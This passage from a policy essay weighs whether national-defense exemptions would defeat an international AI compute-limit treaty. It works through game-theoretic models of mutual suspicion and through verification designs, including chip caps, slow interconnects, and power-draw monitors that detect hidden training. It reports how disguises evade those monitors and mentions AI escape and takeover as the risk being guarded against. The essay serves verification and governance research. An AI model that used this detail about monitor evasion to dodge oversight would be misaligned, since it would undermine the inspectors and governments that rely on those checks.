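- The treaty doesn't cap the size of exempt sites.

If all four premises are true, the governments most able to do a dangerous run could build a site of any size and use it without other countries knowing. The limit would still bind companies, except those working for the defense ministry. A clause that exempts "national defense" from the whole treaty makes the premises about checking and size true, so the conclusion follows for that clause.

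Those two premises don't rule out every exemption, because they aren't true of every possible clause. A treaty could keep a ministry's register of computing jobs closed to inspectors but let them count the chips. If they counted only 50 H100s, the site would need about 19 months to reach 10^24 FLOP. It is less clear whether negotiators could keep a clause that narrow.

Exempting defense projects from the compute limit itself would defeat the limit even if inspectors saw everything. A run above the limit at Site K, Norland's military data center, would then be legal, and inspection would not make it less dangerous.

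The claim that the owner doesn't matter is most convincing for the danger that an AI escapes human control, since chips do the same computations whether an army or a company owns them. It is less convincing for some of the other risks that Scher and colleagues list, which military ownership could reduce or increase. An army that kept its model secret would be less likely than a company to let terrorists use it to develop a biological weapon, but it might be more likely to use the model to start a war or help a government crush its opponents.

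Companies own the largest data centers today, but a treaty would open those data centers to inspectors. Governments would then be the only actors with money, chips and a legal right to secrecy. Even so, the claim about states would be true of only a few governments. Most armed forces could not fill a building like Site K, so exempting them would do little harm unless a richer country or a company moved its project to one of their sites.

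### "Zero exceptions"

The most absolute version of the argument appeared in an online comment on the 2023 draft treaty. The commenter objected to the multinational AGI consortium that the accompanying policy paper would have allowed to exceed the cap. The commenter argued that a cap is needed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely. On this view, it makes no difference whether OpenAI, the US military or an international organization builds it, because the AI could escape and take over despite any amount of security.

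The commenter adds that if the cap is low enough that exceeding it is surely safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own critical projects. If it is so high that nobody can be sure exceeding it is safe, the commenter argues, the consortium can't safely do so either. The commenter also thinks people could accept a rule with "Zero exceptions", but not one that lets a supposedly more responsible group build what nobody else may.

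The dilemma doesn't always hold, because drafters can set a limit well below the level they think dangerous, as Scher and colleagues did. Dozens of existing models used more than 10^24 FLOP, and none has escaped and taken over. A military run at twice the limit would probably be safe too. The commenter could reply that every country would then ask for the same exemption, and the safety margin would soon disappear. That is a good reason to be wary of exemptions, but it is a prediction about bargaining and doesn't show that every exemption is dangerous. The claim about what people would accept is also a guess.

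Other supporters of a compute limit come close to this view. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, anywhere, can be allowed to create a superintelligence even once, and compare the danger of a single one to that of a large thermonuclear war. But their own draft and the one on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both allow some exceptions, and rule out only those that a government can grant itself. That position is more defensible than allowing none. Few people seem to explicitly defend the claim that any defense exemption defeats a compute limit.

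### How suspicion could end the agreement

An exemption could destroy a treaty even if nobody abused it. Suppose Norland has a rival, Eastmark, and both have stopped frontier training. Let *B* be Eastmark's gain from mutual restraint, *L* its loss if Norland secretly wins the race to AGI, and *q* the chance, as Eastmark's leaders see it, that Norland is cheating. Eastmark's expected loss from cheating is *q* times *L*, so restraint pays only while

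*qL* < *B*.

If *L* is ten times *B*, Eastmark no longer benefits from restraint once *q* rises above 10%. This holds even if Norland is innocent, because the inequality depends only on what Eastmark believes.

In this version, Eastmark keeps the gain *B* even if Norland cheats. If cheating wipes out the gain, the condition becomes *qL* < (1 − *q*)*B*, and the threshold falls from 10% to about 9%.

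In the earlier example, finding a large military site raised suspicion to 14% under an exemption and to 77% without one. Both are above Eastmark's threshold, so the treaty would break down in either case. Eastmark would find such a site in 420 of 1,000 cases under the exemption and in 78 without it, so breakdowns would be about five times as frequent under the exemption. In 360 of those 420 breakdowns, Norland would have no AGI project.

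If *L* were only five times *B*, the threshold would be 20%, and Eastmark could tolerate a suspicion of 14%. The exemption would do much less damage. Nobody can measure *L* or *B*, so two ministers with the same satellite images could reasonably disagree about whether to stay in the treaty.

Having more rivals makes the problem worse. If Eastmark faced five countries and saw an independent 3% chance that each was cheating, the chance that at least one was would be about 14%. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to face this kind of choice, perhaps weighing the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

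### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality treats *L* as a loss that Eastmark could avoid by racing. But Eastmark might race and still lose, or win and be unable to control what it had built. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organization RAND, models both possibilities.

In their game, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets AGI first. A country is more likely to win if it alone accelerates, but if either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss that represents catastrophe. The baseline pace is slower development, not a halt, so the game only loosely resembles a compute treaty.

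Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, a country that holds back alone has a 25% chance of winning, and the shared cost is 40. Eastmark's expected payoffs are:

| | Norland holds back | Norland accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Eastmark holds back | 60 | 0 |
| Eastmark accelerates | 40 | 20 |

Eastmark should hold back if it trusts Norland and accelerate if it doesn't, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

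Their game has no *q*, but it is easy to add one. Holding back is then worth 60(1 − *q*) to Eastmark, and accelerating is worth 40(1 − *q*) + 20*q*. Holding back is therefore better until *q* reaches 50%, far above the 10% in the simpler inequality. The threshold is higher because both countries suffer the shared loss once Norland accelerates, whatever Eastmark does, and joining the race would recover only 20.

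More generally, let *g* be the expected gain from accelerating while the other country holds back, before subtracting the shared cost *c*. Restraint is better while

*q* < 1 − *g*/*c*.

In the example, *g* is 20. If the shared cost were 22 instead of 40, restraint would fail above about 9%. If the shared cost were below 20, Eastmark would accelerate even if it trusted Norland completely. The countries would then be in a prisoner's dilemma: each would race, although both would be better off if neither did.

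This creates a tension in the case against exemptions. If AGI is equally dangerous whoever builds it, Eastmark gains little by responding to Norland's cheating by racing to build AGI too. Leaders who believed this would have more reason to sabotage Site K than to copy it. Suspicion would lead to a race mainly if leaders thought they could control AGI and would benefit from winning. The USCC's 2024 recommendation suggests that people who think this are not rare.

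The simple inequality also leaves out time. Abraham and colleagues consider a race over many rounds, in which a country can threaten to accelerate later if its rival cheats. That threat can deter both countries from cheating, but only if they can detect it and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. Otherwise the punishment could come too late. An exempt site hides the cheating, so it would do the most damage when AGI seemed close.

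The inequality also doesn't show what determines *q*. Norland might build a second exempt site because it distrusts Eastmark's first one, and each country would have more reason to distrust the other. Abraham and colleagues' model leaves this out too, since it assumes both countries have the same information and see the risks the same way.

Governments can try to reduce *L*. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that a race becomes dangerous when countries expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose deterring conflict partly by making AI infrastructure more resilient. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack a rival's project. If Eastmark could withstand Norland's success, it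 could tolerate more uncertainty about Site K.

Optimism about cooperation does not make an open-ended defense exemption workable. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) suggests that shared catastrophic risks could create the conditions for cooperation. But Martin and Kelly's sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), favors constraints on AI development that others can verify and independently audit, and a closed military site would prevent both.

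### Would states sign without one?

The best argument for an exemption is that there may be no treaty without it. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes the US government as "aggressively dismissing" global AI governance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the most important decisions to be made within the United States and China, not between them, each guided by national and political self-interest. Scher and colleagues also accept that powerful countries will join their agreement only if it suits those countries' security and economic interests.

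Some evidence suggests that the US and China prefer restraints they choose for themselves. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an earlier case in which each government decided, for its own reasons, to limit the role of AI. They negotiated only when and how to announce the policy. A compute limit that worked this way would need no defense exemption, since outsiders would have no right to inspect anything. But each country would have little besides its own spying to confirm that the other was complying.

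Whether an exemption is worth offering depends on how much it weakens a treaty and how much more likely it makes governments to sign. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments have a 10% chance of signing a strict treaty that would cut the risk of catastrophe by 80%, and a 40% chance of signing one with an exemption that would cut it by 25%. The strict treaty would reduce the risk by 8% on average and the weaker one by 10%, so negotiators should offer the exemption. If the weaker treaty would cut the risk by only 15%, its average would be 6%, and they should insist on the strict one.

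Even a treaty with an open-ended exemption might do some good at first. Companies carry out nearly all known frontier training, and no government is known to have an AGI project. The treaty could stop the companies' largest training runs on the day it took effect, and governments might never use the exemption to start their own. But they could do so at any time, and the companies' idle chips and researchers would make it easier. The treaty might also reassure the public enough to weaken the pressure for a better one.

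Scher and colleagues mention the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not cover underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Testing moved underground, and most of the nuclear tests in history took place there after 1963. The treaty was still worthwhile because moving tests underground greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but moving a dangerous training run into a military building would do much less good.

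The bargaining argument also has to account for China's demands. If the United States demands closed military sites, China will too, and the US Senate would then have to approve a treaty that let China keep secret AI clusters. The treaty could easily lose Senate votes for that reason, even if the exemption won the Pentagon's support.

### Would inspections expose military secrets?

Inspections could reveal military secrets even if inspectors read no files. Just by seeing how busy the chips were, they might notice a sudden rise in image processing and infer that an attack was coming. A defense ministry might also worry about the register of sites. Scher and colleagues want to concentrate chips in declared facilities partly because other countries could then monitor and disable them more easily. That is useful against an AGI project, but a ministry would be much less willing to accept it if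 the same building processed warnings of a missile attack.

This is a serious reason to limit what inspectors see, and perhaps to delay some of their readings, but not to let the ministry carry out a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues want verification methods that give the technical body only the information it needs, but such methods are still immature. Critics of exemptions should acknowledge that, until these methods improve, a government would have to choose between revealing some real secrets and switching off some useful chips.

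### Do ordinary military uses need large clusters?

Defense exemptions probably do defeat a compute limit. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. Suppose 10,000 analysts each use a model with 100 billion weights to process 10 million tokens a day. This takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP a day, or nearly 600 H100s running at 40% of top speed. Real systems would need spare capacity for busy periods, and an army would have many other uses for chips.

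But the analysts are using a model, not training one, so the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow this use under monitoring. To justify an exemption from the limit, a ministry would have to show that no existing or smaller model could do the work.

Other countries would want to monitor the cluster in this example because the ministry could pass the limit in about 50 days if the analysts stopped work and it used their chips for training. A cluster built to meet an honest need can be large enough to cheat with, so the need itself provides little reassurance.

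A ministry might have a better claim to an exemption if a country outside the treaty kept training larger models, because it could argue that it needed an equally capable AI to defend its networks. Scher and colleagues would rely on export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, action against the other country's project. If those measures failed, the pressure for an exemption would be very hard to resist. But every member would have the same excuse, and the treaty might not last long anyway.

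### Keeping options open

A government might want an exemption simply because it doesn't know what it will need. In September 2026 RAND recommended a "Freedom of Action" strategy for the United States in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes its main point as spending money now to keep as many choices as possible. (Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

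RAND argues that the right policy depends on whether dangerous AI is near, whether people could coexist with it, whether countries can cooperate on restraint, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone could suppress a rival's program. All of these are uncertain. If danger is close, the United States should favor policies that give it more time. If one country can gain a decisive lead and the United States thinks it can keep that lead, acting alone may make sense.

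A defense exemption seems to suit this approach. The United States could sign a limit, hold its companies to it, and keep the right to build AGI if a rival broke the limit or the danger turned out to be small. Clark's summary doesn't mention a defense exemption, so this is only an inference about how an official might use RAND's reasoning.

But using a defense exemption to preserve the option to build AGI would mean giving up the option to halt it everywhere. If American military sites were closed to inspectors, Chinese ones would be too, and the United States could no longer confirm that China had stopped. RAND includes a verifiable global halt above set thresholds among the seven broad strategies it compares, and it also recommends building technology to verify possible agreements.

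A government also keeps some freedom under a strict treaty. Scher and colleagues would leave most chips in working order so that people can keep using existing AI. They accept the risk that a country might be able to use those chips to build superintelligence before others could stop it. The working chips are an advantage for an official who wants to be able to resume AI development. The official would have to break the treaty to use them for this, but other countries would have a chance to see the break coming.

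A defense exemption matters little while a government has no interest in a compute limit. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles the strategy RAND calls "Acceleration", which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe. A government that believed in that approach would probably refuse to sign a limit with or without an exemption.

### Cheating without an exemption

Deleting the exemption would not make a treaty safe, because a government could still hide a cluster and lie about it, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons program. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a cluster of 10,000 could pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

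Still, hiding a cluster limits its size. Meta's planned Hyperion data center is expected to have 37 times the computing power of the upper end of that range. Nobody could hide a site that large, but an exemption would let a government build one openly. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a hidden cluster of 100,000 would need a little over three years to match what a site of Hyperion's size could do today.

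Some suspicion would also remain without an exemption. In the earlier example, a search that found no site still left about a 4% chance of a secret project. By the simple inequality, restraint would then fail if *L* were more than about 23 times *B*. Leaders who thought losing the race would be that much worse than giving up mutual restraint, and that racing could prevent the loss, would not trust the treaty even after a clean search.

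## Could a narrower exemption work?

Norland's defense ministry might accept an exemption much narrower than one from the whole treaty. It mostly needs to protect information, such as what its analysts are looking at and how busy they are before an operation. Drafters can try to protect that information while leaving the training limit in force.

### A small exempt stock

The simplest design lets the ministry keep some unmonitored chips, but too few for a forbidden run. At the rate used for Site K, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so 80 of them would take a year to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the ministry could keep about 8,000.

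A narrower exemption would keep the work itself secret and reveal only how many chips there are. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors match chips' identifiers against a declared inventory and check a site's total computing power against an agreed ceiling. They cite as precedent an earlier treaty that allowed a small number of highly structured visits to count specific hardware.

The figure of 80 is generous, because it assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of top speed. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at half of top speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, so 32 would do it in one. At full 8-bit speed, which no real run achieves, 16 would do it in one year. A cautious drafter would therefore choose 16. Scher and colleagues' draft already leaves clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored for everyone, so the ministry could have one that size without a defense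 exemption.

A yearly cap isn't enough. The ministry could train a model on 80 chips for a year, save it, and continue training it the next year. After five years it would have put 5 × 10^24 FLOP into one model without exceeding its yearly allowance. The cap therefore has to limit total use across all years to 80 chip-years, which is equivalent to 16 chips running for five years. It also has to cover every ministry and ally that might pool its chips, since ten linked stocks of 80 chips would pass the limit in about 37 days. Existing models need a tighter cap, because eight chips running for a year could reach the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for retraining them.

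The cap would also have to fall as algorithms improved. If the threefold yearly improvement continued, a cap of 80 chips would fall to 27 after one year, 9 after two and 1 after four. The higher cap of 8,000 would fall to about 100 in four years. The treaty should schedule these cuts in advance and require a vote to cancel them, because the United States or China could veto any cut that needed a vote.

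A stock of 80 could serve about 1,400 of the analysts in the earlier example, who each process 10 million tokens a day. That might be enough for a small intelligence office but not for the owner of Site K. A stock of 8,000 could serve about 137,000 analysts, but it could also exceed 10^24 FLOP in under four days, so a stock that large makes sense only if the parties think the higher limit is safe.

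The ministry could also add hidden chips to its exempt ones, and under the lower limit a few hundred would be enough.

### Keeping large clusters away from military secrets

Inspectors have to enter a military base even to count the chips there. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, where inspections are more likely to leak secrets. They rate this as highly feasible within one to two years.

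Norland's base could keep its radar, its archives and a few small computers. The 100,000 chips would be in a declared building elsewhere, and the analysts would use them over a secure link, much as companies use cloud data centers. START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, offers a precedent. Scher and colleagues note that it barred the United States and the Soviet Union from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, which made the missiles easier to monitor.

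Separation would also make satellite evidence more useful. Baker observes that an undeclared nuclear facility is strong evidence of further violations, because states generally have no peaceful reason for one. If no military base may hold a large cluster, a government has no innocent explanation for one there. In the earlier example, finding such a site would again raise the probability of an AGI project to about 77%, instead of 14%.

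However, inspectors would still not see inside the base. A cluster of 300 chips there would be too small to recognize in satellite images and could exceed the compute limit in 97 days, so other countries would have to rely on chip tracking and informants to detect it. The ministry would object that an enemy could bomb the declared building or cut the link at the start of a war. Some large machines are also going to places that don't suit this arrangement, such as the two supercomputers planned for the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

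### Managed access

If a cluster has to stay at a sensitive site, inspectors can enter under managed access. The ministry might cover its screens, close some rooms and escort the inspectors, who would still see the racks, cables and chips. Nuclear inspectors already have some access to non-nuclear buildings on nuclear sites, but Baker notes that states need not keep accounts of nuclear material there, so inspectors can look around these buildings but have no accounts to audit.

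Scher and colleagues' draft goes further by requiring supervised access for medium-sized training runs, though inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building. An inspector who had read a collection of intercepted messages would still know whose messages Norland can intercept. The draft also requires the owner to give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the final version. A ministry would be very unlikely to hand over a model trained on secrets, so a military version of the rule would probably have to let inspectors test the model inside the building.

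*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, in ways that protect trade secrets. That might suit a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but under the lower limit it would miss clusters of a few hundred chips that could be used to break the treaty. The paper also notes that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on a model for its inspections.

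Operators can switch chips to a different workload soon after inspectors leave. The whistleblower programs that Baker and colleagues describe could help between visits. They would be private and narrow in scope, so an employee could report a forbidden run to inspectors without disclosing anything about the site to the public.

### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors can check Scher and Thiergart's cap on data flow without seeing any code or data. The operator divides the chips into groups of perhaps 128. Links within a group stay fast, but all data entering or leaving it must use a connection of about 1 megabit per second. Links between chips in a data center often exceed 400 gigabits per second.

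Suppose the ministry tries to train a model with 100 billion weights across many groups. Each time the groups combine their corrections, each one has to send 100 billion numbers. At 16 bits per number, this takes about 4 seconds over a 400-gigabit link but 18.5 days over the slow link. Even if the ministry compressed each correction to a single bit, each exchange would take 28 hours, and ordinary training needs many thousands of them. The slow link still carries text quickly, but it is meant to make a large training run take about 100 times as long.

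Inspectors could enforce the cap with cameras and occasional visits, and the networking equipment would need only minor changes. Scher and Thiergart worry most about a hidden radio link, since a connection about as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training. Each group might therefore need an enclosure that blocks radio signals. A government that decided to abandon the treaty could also easily restore the fast links.

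This design works much better with a high limit. A single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 228 days, and Site K would contain about 780 such groups. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take one group more than 60 years. Inspectors could require smaller groups, but these may be too small to run the best models. Scher and Thiergart mention a model with 405 billion weights that can't run at 16-bit precision on a server with eight H100s.

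### Can power readings reveal hidden training?

In 2026, researchers tested several ways to tell whether chips are training a model or only running one. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power use and temperature. They identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip, but with only 43% to 87% accuracy on the hardest disguised cases. The ministry would also control the equipment that reports the readings, so a rival could rely on them only if the chips had tamper-resistant hardware.

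An outside sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways to disguise training. A detector hardened against disguises caught at least 99% of training under three of them and 48% to 88% under the fourth, which an extra rule raised to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

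Both of those detectors learned from examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a monitor from a reference recording of permitted work and designed it to flag anything else. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded stretches of training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the ministry corrupts the reference recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely, though the ministry would want them to see as little as possible.

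*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests a single meter for a whole data center, though only on simulated data. The meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and, over a day, at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise. It was also set off by some other jobs with a regular rhythm. In small-scale training, the best disguise raised the computation needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. That extra computation would hardly stop a site as large as Site K, where a seven-hour run would take 14 to 26 hours. A run the size of Grok 4's would be much harder to hide because it would last for months, giving the meter many more chances to detect it.

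Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place, because the energy used per operation varies and the operator can influence it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity, a figure that can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. Extra access, including the right to re-run declared work, reduced the figure to 5.9%. If that share held at Site K, hidden work could still use the equivalent of 5,900 H100s at top speed, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in two days.

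Re-running secret work would also require a data center that both Norland and its rivals trusted, which nobody has built. The verification team that Hastings-Woodhouse wants inside an American AGI project could develop such a facility and test the sensors on the project's own chips.

### Fingerprints and cryptographic proofs

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway that would handle all the data entering or leaving a data center. The operator would keep the original data, and inspectors would receive only hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can reconstruct the data. Inspectors could later choose a hash and have the operator send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to them. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200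 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

The gateway exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would make it hard to secretly get the results of a forbidden training run out of the building, but it would not directly prevent the run, so it would help little if the ministry was content to use the model on site. Cankaya and colleagues also had commercial chatbot traffic in mind, and a ministry might refuse to store all its secret messages for later checks.

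Cryptography can also help prove that a declared model produced a particular answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the operator commits to the model's weights without revealing them. But the operator has to make the model's architecture (its layers and the connections between them) public, and a ministry might consider that secret too. A proof about one job also doesn't show what the neighboring chips were doing.

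### Secret use without secret training

An exemption could let a defense ministry keep its use of AI secret while all its training remained subject to the limit. Scher and colleagues' draft already lets governments run existing models, so the exemption would mainly hide the ministry's prompts and the models' outputs. Inspectors would still need the technical checks to confirm that the chips weren't being used for training. Chips that could run models but not train them would be a better solution, and Scher and Thiergart think work on them should start early.

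Running a model can also help build a better one. If existing models were good enough at AI research, the ministry could use thousands of copies to develop more efficient algorithms. A power meter would correctly show that the chips were only running models. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on training would not be enough once someone had trained a model that could automate much of AI development. An exemption for running models, if agreed before then, could block the controls needed afterward.

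### Temporary exemptions

Other countries could approve each exemption for a fixed period. The expiry date could follow a rule in Scher and colleagues' draft, which lets the head of the technical body change the agreement's thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. Norland might request 30 days to train a model that defends its power grid against a new kind of cyberattack.

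In 30 days, Site K could perform about 10^26 FLOP, or 100 times the limit. If the exemption only kept inspectors away for that long, it could cover no more than about 970 chips without making a forbidden run possible. If it lifted the limit itself, it would need a separate ceiling in FLOP, and computation under renewals would have to count toward the same total.

Norland would have to explain the project to the countries whose approval it needed, so this design allows less secrecy than the others. The permission would expire, but the ministry would still have the model unless inspectors supervised its deletion. The United States and China might also approve each other's projects as part of a bargain, and the limit would then restrain everyone except them.

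### A joint project instead of national ones

Governments could instead give up national exemptions and run one project together, like the multinational consortium proposed in 2023. Their armed forces could keep their secrets because the project would not need military sites or data. Every member could have staff on site, who would learn far more than they could from a power meter. This would require a new institution but no new verification technology.

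If Norland's rival, Eastmark, belonged to the project, it would have less to fear from the project's success, but countries outside the project would not have that reassurance. One of the four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is a US-led partnership of allies and companies. China would probably see this partnership as an American project with extra funding.

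Even a project that included both superpowers could fail. The host country might seize the building, or researchers might take the methods home to a secret national program. Joint ownership also wouldn't stop an AI from escaping human control. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for lifting their restrictions, along with years of success in making AI safe.

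### Combining the designs

The table shows whether each premise of the case against exemptions would still be true under each design.

| Design | A run is equally dangerous whoever owns the chips | States are best able to exceed the limit | Other countries can't check the site | The site has no size cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small exempt stock | True, but the stock is too small for a forbidden run | True | True, except for the chip count | False |
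| Separation | True | True | False at the declared site, but true at the base | False at the base |
| Managed access and technical checks | True | True | Partly false | True, unless the treaty adds a cap |
| Secret use without training | True | True | Partly false, with the same checks | True, unless the treaty adds a cap |
| Temporary exemption | True | True | False, if inspectors supervise the run | False, if the approval sets a ceiling |
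| Joint project | True | Less true, if members end their national projects | False for members | True, unless members agree on a cap |

A cap and technical checks would work better together than separately. Suppose power readings and re-running leave 5.9% of a site's capacity unexplained. At a site with about 540 H100s, the unexplained capacity would equal 32 chips running at top speed, which would take a year to reach 10^24 FLOP. The site could still do nearly all the work of the 10,000 analysts in the earlier example, who needed almost 600 chips. Norland could put the site in a declared building away from its bases and let inspectors count the chips without telling them what the analysts were asking.

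If the ministry expelled the inspectors and used all 540 chips for training, other countries would have about 54 days to respond before the training passed the limit. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would, by the same calculation, allow about 54,000 chips, or roughly half of Site K. Both figures assume that measurements on one older chip hold for a large cluster of newer ones, and that Norland lets a trusted facility re-run its secret work.
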